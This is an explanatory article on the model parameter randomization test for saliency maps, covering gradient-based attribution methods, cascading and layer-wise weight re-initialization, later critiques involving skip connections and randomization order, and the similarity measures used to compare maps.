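# The model parameter randomization test for saliency maps

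## What the test checks and the maps it is applied to

The model parameter randomization test checks saliency maps, which are heatmaps laid over an image to show which pixels mattered to a neural network's output. To run it, one computes a map from a trained network, replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, computes the map again for the same image and compares the two. A method passes if its maps change substantially and fails if they stay much the same, because a map that looks the same for both networks cannot show something that only the trained network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) described the test under this name in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and ran it on the methods in common use at the time, some of which failed.

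### The classifier

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, $x \in \mathbb{R}^d$, and returns one score for each class it knows. In between lie the layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and, except at the very top, puts the result through a simple non-linear function $\phi$. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole network in one line:

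$$f(x) = W^m \phi(W^{m-1} \phi(\dots \phi(W^1 x + b^1) \dots) + b^{m-1}) + b^m$$

Here $W^1$ belongs to the bottom layer, nearest the input, and $W^m$ to the top layer, nearest the output. The function $\phi$ is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(z, 0)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights (filters) across the image. These layers fit the same formula once the image is rearranged into columns. Each filter produces a feature map, an array laid out like the image, with high values where the filter's pattern appears.

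One of the networks in *Sanity Checks* sorts handwritten digits from the MNIST data set into ten classes. It has two convolutional layers, the first with 32 filters and the second with 64, each followed by a pooling step that shrinks the feature maps. Above them are a layer of 1,024 units and a top layer with ten outputs. After training, the network classified 99.2 percent of the test images correctly.

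The top layer outputs raw scores called logits. The softmax then turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Saliency methods usually explain a logit rather than a probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave a reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they generated artificial images to represent a class: one can raise a class's probability merely by lowering the scores of the other classes, which has little to do with the class itself.

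People choose a network's architecture, which is the number, kind and arrangement of its layers. The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them to the data.

### What a saliency map should show

Simonyan and his co-authors wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a trained network's score for a given class. If the network were linear, with score $S_c(x) = w_c^T x + b_c$, the size of each weight would determine the ranking. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. Where the derivative is large, a small change to the pixel changes the score a lot.

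They also expected such pixels to lie on the object, and tested this by using the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Using a network trained only on class labels, they got a top-five error of 46.4 percent, compared with 29.9 percent for the winner, whose method was not restricted in this way. The result showed that the maps carried information about where objects were. It did not show that the maps identified what the network relied on, which is much harder to check.

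Nobody has a correct map to compare a method's maps with. Wang and colleagues point out that a method must divide a single prediction among $d$ pixels, which can be done in infinitely many ways. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, resorted to judging maps by eye, looking for highlights that stay on the object and off the background. But a map that misses the object may be a bad map, or a good map of a network that relies on the wrong part of the image. The randomization test doesn't need a correct map because it only compares a method's maps with each other.

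### The methods and their formulas

Below, $S$ is the logit of the class one wants to explain, $E(x)$ is the map, and $\odot$ means multiplication element by element.

The gradient map is the derivative of the logit with respect to the input:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

A single backward pass through the network computes every entry of the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values of these entries and, for colour images, kept the largest value across each pixel's colour channels. Other researchers keep the signs.

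Gradient times input multiplies that derivative by the pixel values:

$$E_{\text{grad}\odot\text{input}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) justifies the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. In a linear model, the product is $x_i w_i$, the pixel's exact contribution to the score. However, the product is always zero for a pixel whose value is 0. In Smilkov and colleagues' example of a black ball on a white background, the ball can never show up on the map if black is coded as 0, however well the network recognizes it.

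Integrated gradients deals with saturation, the case where a feature matters but the function has gone flat at the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ it rises from 0 to 1, yet its gradient at 2 is zero. Their remedy is to choose a baseline $\bar{x}$, an input that stands for the absence of any feature, and to average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

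$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\bigg|_{\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})} d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full rise. In general, the scores add up to $S(x) - S(\bar{x})$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. For images the baseline is usually black, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still gives the black image as its example, with the condition that the network should score the baseline near zero.

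SmoothGrad averages the maps of $N$ noisy copies of the image:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x + g_i), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The map $E$ inside the sum is usually the gradient, but any other map can be used. Smilkov et al. found that noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel value range generally worked well, and that using more than 50 copies hardly changed the maps.

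VarGrad takes the same noisy copies and computes the variance of each pixel's score where SmoothGrad computes the mean:

$$E_{\text{VG}}(x) = \mathrm{Var}_i\,\big(E(x + g_i)\big)$$

A variance is never negative, so these maps have no signs to lose.

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at a ReLU whose input was negative on the way forward. The rule of Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, blocks it there and also wherever the returning signal is negative:

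$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0] \cdot R^{l+1}$$

where $f^l$ is the input to the ReLU, $R^{l+1}$ the signal arriving from above and $R^l$ the signal passed down. The result is sharper than a gradient map but, as Springenberg and colleagues note, it is no longer a true gradient of anything the network computes.

Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer and never reaches the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the logit over all $Z$ positions of each feature map $A^k$, which gives that feature map a weight, and then add up the weighted feature maps and discard what is negative:

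$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The map is coarse (14 by 14 cells in the networks they used), and one enlarges it to the size of the image.

Guided Grad-CAM is the product of that enlarged map and the guided backpropagation map:

$$E_{\text{guided Grad-CAM}} = E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} \odot E_{\text{GBP}}$$

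Selvaraju and colleagues combined guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM to get maps that were both detailed and specific to one class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation showed fine detail but gave nearly the same map for either animal, while Grad-CAM gave a distinct but blurry map for each.

### The argument for randomizing the weights

Put as an argument, the reasoning is short.

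1. Whatever a network learned from its training data is in its weights.
2. An explanation of what the network learned must therefore depend on the weights.
3. So if a map stays the same when random numbers replace the weights, it does not explain what the network learned.

The first step is hard to dispute. Take two networks of one architecture, one trained and the other not, and give them the same image. The weights are the only thing in which they differ. (The word has to cover biases and any other numbers that training sets.)

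A good map should not react to every change in the weights. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights and biases of one layer and halving the weights of the layer above leaves the outputs unchanged for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that two networks with identical outputs should get identical maps, a requirement they call implementation invariance, and by that standard a map that changed in this case would be at fault. The weights matter to an explanation only through the function they produce. Randomizing them, however, destroys that function and leaves a classifier that guesses.

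A map that survives randomization can depend only on the image and the architecture, which randomization leaves unchanged. An edge detector, a classical image-processing tool, uses the image alone. It marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues placed its output beside the saliency maps of a trained network to show how alike they can look. An edge detector run on a photograph of a bird outlines the bird, and a viewer who already knows that the network classified the image as a bird will easily mistake the outline for the reason for that classification.

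Even without training, a network's architecture carries some information. Earlier research had shown that a simple linear classifier does surprisingly well on features extracted by a convolutional network with random weights. A map that fails the test might therefore still be informative about the architecture, and "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" allows for its use where knowledge of the architecture is enough. Such a map can't help debug a particular trained model, because randomizing the weights removes any bug that training introduced but leaves the map largely unchanged. The conclusion in step 3 therefore applies to a particular purpose, and someone who wants a map for a different purpose can accept the test result and still use the method.

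### A necessary condition and not a sufficient one

The smallest example in *Sanity Checks* is a linear function of two inputs, $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Its gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$ for every input. Suppose training produced the weights $(3, 0.5)$ and randomization replaces them with $(-0.2, 1.1)$. The map changes in the same way, so the gradient passes the test.

On this linear model, SmoothGrad gives the same map as the gradient because the slope is the same at every noisy copy of the input. For the same reason, VarGrad gives $(0, 0)$ before and after randomization, so it fails the test. Gradient times input gives $(w_1 x_1, w_2 x_2)$, as does integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. At the input $(4, 1)$, both maps are $(12, 0.5)$, and the entries add up to the output of 12.5, as required by completeness. The derivation in the paper mistakenly gives half these values, but this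 doesn't affect the order of the scores. With the random weights, the map becomes $(-0.8, 1.1)$. If $x_1$ were 0, the first entry would be 0 under any weights, because these maps depend on the input, which the test leaves unchanged, as well as on the weights.

Now take a method that swaps the gradient's two entries and returns $(w_2, w_1)$. For the trained model it gives $(0.5, 3)$, which wrongly ranks the second input far above the first, since a unit change in the first moves the output six times as much. The method still passes the test, because randomization changes its map to $(1.1, -0.2)$, as large a change as the gradient's. A method could even use the weights to seed a random number generator and return the resulting noise. Its map would explain nothing about the model, even though it would be sensitive to the slightest change in any weight.

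Any explanation of a trained network must therefore depend on the weights, but many useless maps do too. A method that fails the test is unsuitable for tasks that depend on the model, while one that passes may still use the weights in the wrong way. When Adebayo and colleagues set out the logic of the test, they describe rejecting methods whose invariances do not suit the task, but they do not infer that a method that passes produces faithful maps.

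### Three papers from 2018

The test first appeared in a workshop paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer, Goodfellow and Kim (2018) randomized the parameters of three networks and reported that the maps stayed similar, both visually and by rank correlation. They suspected that the maps mostly reflect the simple features that the lower layers extract, and that the architecture largely determines those features even when the weights are random.

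Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied in June of that year with *A Note About*. For their own method, they attributed the similarity to how the workshop paper had compared the maps, in particular to its dropping the plus and minus signs. They said explicitly that they had not shown the methods to be trustworthy.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* superseded the workshop paper. It appeared at NeurIPS later in 2018, with Michael Muelly and Moritz Hardt as additional authors. It compares maps with and without their signs, and it no longer faults all of the methods. It adds a second test, which retrains the network on shuffled labels and checks whether the maps change.

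The paper summarizes its results in a line that later papers have had to address: "Gradients & GradCAM pass the sanity checks, while Guided BackProp & Guided GradCAM fail". This summary needs two qualifications. The paper's next sentence treats the remaining methods separately, because their maps could look much the same after randomization even though the ranking of the pixels had changed. The paper also sets no numerical threshold for how much a map must change to pass, so each verdict depends on the networks, images and similarity measures used.

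## Re-initializing the weights, in cascade or one layer at a time

Adebayo and colleagues randomized trained networks in two ways, both of which produce networks that are partly trained and partly random. Cascading randomization re-initializes the top layer, then the next one down as well, and so on until every layer is random. Independent randomization re-initializes one layer at a time while all the others keep their learned weights.

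### The two procedures

To run the cascade:

1. Choose an image and a class, and compute the saliency map from the trained network. This is the reference map.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers.
3. Compute the map again for the same image and class, and compare it with the reference map.
4. Keep the random weights in place, re-initialize the next layer down as well, and repeat step 3.
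5. Go on until the bottom layer is random too. The last comparison is the one for full randomization.

To randomize layers independently:

1. Compute the reference map as above.
2. Re-initialize one layer and leave every other layer as it was after training.
3. Compute the map again and compare it with the reference map.
4. Put that layer's learned weights back.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other layers.

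The cascade shows how many layers, starting from the top, must be re-initialized before the map changes. If the map changes as soon as the top layer is re-initialized, the method depends on that layer. The later steps then reveal little about the lower layers, because the top layer stays random throughout. If the map changes only when the cascade nears the lowest layers, the method depends little on the upper layers, where the network turns its features into a decision.

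Independent randomization shows which layer the map depends on, since only one layer differs from the trained network at a time. Its weakness is that a network with one random layer may still work much as it did before.

The two procedures together can test the idea that the maps mostly reflect the lower layers. In the workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues put this idea into a formula. They wrote the network as $f(g(x;\gamma);\theta)$, with lower layers $g$ and upper layers $f$, and the map as

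$$E(x) \propto h(g(x;\gamma))$$

where $h$ stands for whatever the particular method does. A map of this form would survive the cascade until the damage reached $g$, and would react to independent randomization only in the layers of $g$. Guided backpropagation comes close to this. In a correction published with their code, Adebayo and colleagues state that its map is invariant to the weights of the higher layers but becomes distorted once the lower layers are random.

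Adebayo and colleagues found that the two procedures gave similar results for the methods they tested. A NeurIPS reviewer had asked for a figure or numbers showing how similar, and the published appendix plots both sets of results side by side for the MNIST networks.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, three hidden ReLU units and one output. Hidden unit $k$ has a weight vector $w_k$ and a top weight $v_k$, and there are no biases:

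$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{3} v_k \,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k \cdot x), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = \sum_{k:\, w_k \cdot x > 0} v_k\, w_k$$

The gradient is therefore a sum over the hidden units that are switched on, each contributing its own weight vector times its top weight.

Let the input be $(2, 1)$, the learned hidden weights $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and the learned top weights $(1,-1,2)$. The hidden units receive 2, 1 and 1, so all three are on, and the output is $2 - 1 + 2 = 3$. The gradient map is

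$$1\cdot(1,0) - 1\cdot(0,1) + 2\cdot(1,-1) = (3,-3)$$

If we draw new top weights, $(-1, 2, 1)$, and leave the hidden layer unchanged, the same three units stay on and the map becomes $(-1,0) + (0,2) + (1,-1) = (0,1)$. Randomizing only the top layer is both the first step of the cascade and one of the independent randomizations, so the two procedures always share one comparison.

To randomize the hidden layer independently, we restore the old top weights and draw new hidden weights $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,1)$. The units now receive 1, 2 and $-1$. The third unit is off, so the map is $(0,1) - (1,0) = (-1,1)$. When both layers are random, as at the end of the cascade, the map is $-1\cdot(0,1) + 2\cdot(1,0) = (2,-1)$.

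Another method ignores the top weights and returns the gradient of the summed hidden activations. Its map is $(1,0)+(0,1)+(1,-1) = (2,0)$ with the learned hidden layer and $(0,1)+(1,0) = (1,1)$ with the random one.

| Hidden layer | Top layer | Output | Gradient map | Map that ignores the top weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| learned | learned | 3 | (3, −3) | (2, 0) |
| learned | random | 1 | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
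| random | learned | −1 | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| random | random | 3 | (2, −1) | (1, 1) |

Randomizing any layer changes the gradient. The other map stays at $(2,0)$ after the first step of the cascade and changes at the second. Both methods would therefore pass a test that checked only the final step, even though the other map does not depend on how the network uses its hidden features.

### The networks and random draws of 2018

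The main network in the 2018 experiments was Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Adebayo and colleagues used a publicly available copy with a top-five accuracy of 93.9 percent. They re-initialized the network block by block in 17 steps. Inception v3 consists mostly of these blocks, each with several sets of filters of different sizes side by side.

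At each step they replaced the filter weights, the biases and the batch-norm variables. Batch normalization normalizes each feature map with a stored mean and variance, then applies a learned scale and offset. Training sets all four, so leaving them unchanged in a block would preserve part of what the network had learned.

The small networks were the convolutional network described earlier and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no convolutions and in which every unit takes input from the whole layer below. The MLP has hidden layers of 2,500 and 1,500 units and ten outputs, and it reached 98.7 percent accuracy on the MNIST test set. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" trained both kinds of network on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, which has small grey images of clothing in place of digits, and re-initialized them one layer at a time. The paper also fully randomized an Inception v4 network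 that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays.

The new weights came from a truncated normal distribution, a normal distribution with its tails cut off. For the convolutional network, this distribution had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The results also held with weights drawn from a uniform distribution.

### Choices that can affect the result

#### Initialization

The same NeurIPS reviewer asked which initialization the paper used and, if it differed from the one used to start training, why. Another reviewer found the answer only in the supplement. The obvious argument for reusing the original scheme is that it recreates the network as it was before training, so the comparison isolates what training added.

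Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, reset their layers with a widely used scheme for ReLU networks by Kaiming He and co-authors. It sets the standard deviation of the weights to $\sqrt{2/n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to a unit, so that signals neither vanish nor explode as they pass through the network. In the second convolutional layer of the 2018 MNIST network, each unit has $5 \times 5 \times 32 = 800$ inputs, so the scheme would give 0.05, five times the value used. In the first layer, where each unit has 25 inputs, it would give 0.28.

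This difference has a limited effect in a top-down cascade. If the new biases are zero, multiplying the new weights of a ReLU network by a positive constant multiplies the logits and the gradient map by a positive constant. This preserves the order of the pixels and affects only comparisons that depend on the size of the scores.

Independent randomization is more sensitive to the scale of the new weights. If a middle layer is given very small weights, it passes almost no signal to the next layer, whose learned biases then largely determine which of its ReLUs are active, regardless of the image. Repeating the test with uniform draws suggests that the shape of the distribution doesn't matter, but the paper gives no range for those draws, so the repeat doesn't show whether scale matters.

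#### Block size

The fewer layers each step re-initializes, the more precisely one can say where the map changed. For the same Inception v3, the figure in Adebayo and colleagues' workshop paper has nine steps, one of which covers five convolutional layers near the input. Binder and colleagues re-initialized the top layer of a ResNet-50 and then moved down by roughly one block of convolutions at a time. Because the third step, for example, covers different layers in different papers, one has to name the layers when reporting where the map changed.

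A run can also stop too early. By default, the *Model Randomization Metric* in Xplique, a software library for testing explanation methods, randomizes only the top 25 percent of the layers. A map that depends mainly on the lower three quarters could look unchanged under this setting but change a great deal under full randomization.

#### Random seeds

A single random draw of the weights can give a misleading result. In the toy network, the random top weights could have been $(1,-2,1)$, which give the map $(2,-3)$, close to the original $(3,-3)$. Such a chance match is much rarer in a network with millions of weights, but the similarity between the original and randomized maps still varies from draw to draw.

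The curves in the workshop paper are averages over 200 images, with a band of one standard deviation that shows how much the result varies between images. For ImageNet, the images came from ten classes, including banjo and scuba diving. Measuring variation between random draws of the weights requires repeating the randomization with different seeds. Binder and colleagues did this with five seeds for VGG-16, a plain stack of convolutional and fully connected layers. Xplique uses one fixed seed by default, which makes a run repeatable but doesn't show how the result would differ with other draws.

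#### The explained class

A network with random weights will usually predict a different class from the trained one. If one explains whatever class the network now predicts, a method could pass the test merely because the explained class changed, since even the trained network can give different maps for "cat" and "dog".

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) defines the test with the same input $x$ and the same class $y$ for the original and the randomized network. Binder and colleagues also explained the logit of the true class, such as "golf ball" or "church", before and after randomization. Once the top layer is random, the "golf ball" logit is unrelated to golf balls. Keeping the class fixed still makes sense, because only the weights then change between the two maps.

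### From the top down or from the bottom up

The main results of Adebayo and colleagues all use the top-down order, from the logits toward the input. The reviewer who asked about initialization also asked what would happen if the layers were randomized from input to output, and whether the classifier layer would still matter most. The reviewer also pointed out that the submitted draft described the order inconsistently, in one place as running from the input up to a given layer and in the figures as running from the logits down. The appendix includes a bottom-up run, captioned "Reverse Cascading Randomization".

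The later case for the bottom-up order starts from what a top-down cascade leaves in place. Binder and colleagues write the partly randomized network as

$$f(x, \theta_R) = g(\phi(x), \theta_R)$$

where $\phi$ is the lower part with its learned weights and $g$ the upper part with random weights $\theta_R$. If $\phi$ does not respond to some pixel, then no choice of $g$ can make the output respond to it, and a faithful map must give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization. In the toy network, if all three hidden units had a weight of zero on the second input, the second entry of the gradient would be zero under any top weights.

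They illustrated this on VGG-16 by keeping the layers up to the twelfth and randomizing the rest. They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back down the network and at each unit divides it among the inputs according to their contributions. With all five random seeds, grass and the surface of a lake remained irrelevant, while the outlines of a fish and a golf ball still stood out. They add that strongly activated features in the lower layers tend to keep dominating the output, whatever the random weights above them. Randomizing from the bottom up removes those features at the start, so they suggest that it might be a better test.

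Hedström and colleagues compared top-down and bottom-up randomization on VGG-16 and on ResNet-18, a network with skip connections, and measured the similarity of the maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM). The maps from all the methods changed more when randomization started at the bottom, and the differences between methods became smaller. The maps from guided backpropagation and one variant of LRP, which had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomization, changed clearly under bottom-up randomization. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

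To find out why, they randomized only the first or only the last layer and looked at LRP maps for both an intermediate layer and the output. Randomizing the first layer changed both maps. Randomizing the last layer changed only the output map, and changed it less than randomizing the first layer did. The intermediate map was bound to stay the same in the second case, since it cannot depend on weights above the layer it explains, so the smaller change in the output map is more informative.

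The bottom-up order also has a drawback, as the toy network shows. For the method that ignores the top weights, randomizing the hidden layer changes the map from $(2,0)$ to $(1,1)$. In a bottom-up run, the map would therefore change at the first step, and no later step would reveal that the method never used the top layer. A top-down run would reveal this at the first step, because the map would stay the same. The bottom-up order thus favors methods that use only the lower layers, so a finding that every method does better under it is weak evidence that it is the better test.

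Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that bottom-up randomization needs further empirical validation. They also propose skipping the intermediate steps and comparing only the trained network with a fully random one. The order of randomization then doesn't matter, because both orders end with a fully random network, but the test no longer shows which layers the map depends on.

### Checking that the output has changed

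A map should change only if the function it explains has changed, so one should check at every step whether the function has changed. In the workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues print the network's accuracy on 1,000 images beside each block of the Inception v3 diagram, starting at 97 percent before any randomization. Hedström and colleagues also tracked accuracy, and on both of their networks it fell to about 0.001, chance level for 1,000 classes, as soon as they randomized the first layer in either order.

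Accuracy at chance shows that the classifier no longer works, but it doesn't measure how much the network changes after that, because accuracy stays near chance. The logits carry more information if one compares many of them. In the toy network, the output is 3 both with the learned weights and with both layers random, but this is a coincidence at one input. At $(1,2)$, the trained network gives $-1$ and the random one gives 1.

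Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of ResNet-34 at a time, keeping the learned weights in the other layers. They plotted all 1,000 class logits from before randomization against those from after it and found a significant correlation. The conference version of the same title (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) labels the four layers they tried, one from each of the network's four stages.

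The cause is the skip connection. A residual network such as ResNet-34 consists of blocks that add something to their input and pass on the sum. If $\phi(x)$ enters the block and $F$ is the path through its weighted layers, the output of the block is

$$\phi(x) + F(\phi(x); \theta_R)$$

The term $\phi(x)$ travels along the skip connection, which usually has no weights to randomize. Now suppose that the layers above the block are approximately linear near this image, and let $v_c$ be the weights with which they turn the block's output into the logit of class $c$. Leaving out a constant, the logit is

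$$\hat f_c(x;\theta_R) = \underbrace{v_c \cdot F(\phi(x);\theta_R)}_{A_c(x;\theta_R)} + \underbrace{v_c \cdot \phi(x)}_{B_c(x)}$$

Randomizing the layer changes $A_c$ and leaves $B_c$ as it was. How strongly the old and new logits correlate depends on which term is larger. If the two terms are uncorrelated across the classes, if the old and new values of $A_c$ are uncorrelated too, and if $A_c$ has the same variance before and after, the correlation is

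$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(B)}{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B)}$$

With three times as much variance in the skip term as in the weighted term, this comes to 0.75.

The map divides in the same way. For any method that is linear in the function it explains, as the gradient is, the map of the sum is the sum of the maps:

$$E\{\hat f_c\} = E\{A_c\} + E\{B_c\}$$

Adding a skip connection from the input to the output of the toy network, with weights $(10,-10)$, makes the gradient $(3,-3) + (10,-10) = (13,-13)$. Randomizing the hidden layer as before changes it to $(-1,1) + (10,-10) = (9,-9)$. The hidden layer's contribution has reversed its signs, but the map still points in the same direction, as it should, because the output at $(2,1)$ has only fallen from 13 to 9.

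Binder and colleagues observed the same thing in ResNet-34 when they randomized a convolution in the last residual block. They used LRP to separate the part of the map that came through the skip connection from the part that came through the weighted path. The weighted part changed a great deal, but the map as a whole stayed much the same because the skip part was stronger and hardly changed.

If a saliency map stays the same after one layer of a residual network is randomized independently, this is therefore evidence against the method only if the logits have changed. Randomizing a whole residual block at once doesn't guarantee that they change, because the skip connection bypasses the block. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) mainly used Inception v3, which has no additive skip connections.

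This problem affects the cascade less because it begins with the top layer, which has no skip connection around it. The weights $v_c$ are therefore already random when the cascade reaches the first residual block. This explains how accuracy on ResNet-18 could fall to chance after one layer in Hedström and colleagues' experiment while the logits of ResNet-34 stayed correlated in Binder and colleagues'. The skip connections still carry the lower layers' features upwards during a cascade, which limits how much a faithful map can change before those layers are also randomized.

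As a remedy, Binder and colleagues suggest leaving out the part of the map that comes through the skip path and testing only whether the rest changes. This requires a method whose maps can be split by path, and a separate analysis for each architecture. They concede that the test would then no longer be universal.

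## Measuring how much a map has changed

Each step of the test produces a pair of maps whose similarity has to be measured. Adebayo and colleagues used four measures: the Spearman rank correlation of the signed scores, the Spearman rank correlation of the absolute scores, the structural similarity index (SSIM) and the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). Identical maps score 1 on all four. But the measures depend on different properties of a map, so the same saliency method can pass on one and fail on another.

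### Rank correlation with and without signs

To get the Spearman correlation of two maps $A$ and $B$, one replaces every score by its rank within its own map and correlates the ranks:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_{R(A)R(B)}}{\sigma_{R(A)}\,\sigma_{R(B)}}$$

The numerator is the covariance of the two sets of ranks, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. If no two pixels of a map tie, there is a shortcut that uses only the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each of the $n$ pixels:

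$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Rank correlation depends only on how the pixels rank by value, so multiplying a map by a positive constant doesn't affect it. It also doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbors. If a map of thin lines moved sideways by one pixel, a viewer would hardly notice, but the rank correlation could drop sharply.

Before ranking, one has to decide what to do with the signs. In a signed map, the sign gives the direction of a pixel's effect on the logit. Taking absolute values keeps the strength of the effect and drops the direction. Here is a map of five pixels before and after randomization:

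| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Randomized score | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Signed rank, original | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Signed rank, randomized | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Squared difference | 16 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Absolute rank, both maps | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 22, so the signed correlation is $1 - 132/120 = -0.1$. The absolute correlation is 1.0, because the order of the absolute scores is the same in both maps. The method therefore passes the test on signed scores but fails it on absolute scores. Pixel 1 accounts for most of the difference between the two correlations, because it went from the strongest evidence for the class to the strongest evidence against it.

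The appropriate comparison depends on whether the signs of a method's scores are meaningful. Hedström and colleagues took absolute values for absolute gradients and SmoothGrad, where they considered the sign irrelevant to importance. They kept only the positive scores for Grad-CAM and left the signs of all other methods unchanged. They could have kept the signs for SmoothGrad too, since an average of signed gradients is also signed.

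Some papers use the Pearson correlation, which is computed from the scores themselves rather than their ranks and so gives large scores more weight. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports both the Pearson and the rank correlation for its own saliency maps. When the classification layer was random, the absolute rank correlation fell more steeply than the absolute Pearson correlation. A few very large scores that stay in place can keep the Pearson correlation high even when the order of the other pixels changes.

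### SSIM and HOG similarity

SSIM treats the two maps as pictures. A small window, 5 pixels wide in the 2018 experiments, slides over both maps at once, and each position gets a score. Binder and colleagues give the formula as

$$\frac{C_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{C_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \times \frac{C_2 + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{C_2 + \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B)}$$

where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the means of the two maps' scores inside the window, and the variances and the covariance cover the same window. The SSIM of the two maps is the average over all window positions. Unlike rank correlation, it depends on whether the same local pattern appears in the same place.

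If we treat the five pixels as one window and leave out the small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$, the absolute maps have an SSIM of 0.95 and the signed maps 0.06. The signed value is positive only because it is the product of two negative factors. The factor with the means is −1, because the means are 0.12 and −0.12, and the factor with the covariance is −0.06. This can make SSIM misleading for signed maps. If every score in a map changed sign, both factors would be close to −1 wherever the local mean is well away from zero, and the SSIM there would be close to 1.

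The constants keep the fractions stable when the denominators are small. They are usually $C_1 = (0.01L)^2$ and $C_2 = (0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the width of the range of possible scores. For scores between −1 and 1, $C_2$ is 0.0036. In a window where both maps have a standard deviation of only 0.02 and their patterns are unrelated, the covariance factor is 0.82. Two maps that are both nearly blank in a region therefore count as similar there, even if their faint patterns are unrelated.

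HOG similarity compares the directions of edges in two maps. At each pixel, it finds the direction in which the score changes fastest, and how fast. It then divides each map into cells, 16 by 16 pixels in the 2018 paper, and makes a histogram for each cell of how much change runs in each direction. The similarity is the Pearson correlation between the two maps' histograms. An edge can move within its cell without much effect on the result. The usual version, including the scikit-image function used in 2018, treats opposite directions as the same, so reversing every sign in a map leaves its histograms unchanged.

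HOG similarity can also stay high for reasons unrelated to the network. LIME and KernelSHAP can score patches of an image instead of single pixels, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs both on 80 patches per image. An algorithm draws the patch boundaries from the image alone, so the same outlines can appear in the maps of a trained and a random network even if the patches' scores are in a completely different order.

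Adebayo and colleagues computed both Spearman correlations for all their networks on ImageNet, MNIST and Fashion MNIST. They computed SSIM and HOG similarity only for ImageNet, using signed maps, because they considered these measures suited to natural images and the structure of the small MNIST and Fashion MNIST images somewhat artificial. HOG is also hard to apply to MNIST because the images are 28 pixels wide, so only one whole 16-pixel cell fits into each.

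### Normalization

Scores can differ by orders of magnitude between maps, so researchers usually rescale the maps before comparing them. Adebayo and colleagues scaled every map to the range −1 to 1. They acknowledged in a footnote that this can hide special properties of a method, such as the completeness of integrated gradients, but argued that it doesn't affect how viewers perceive the maps.

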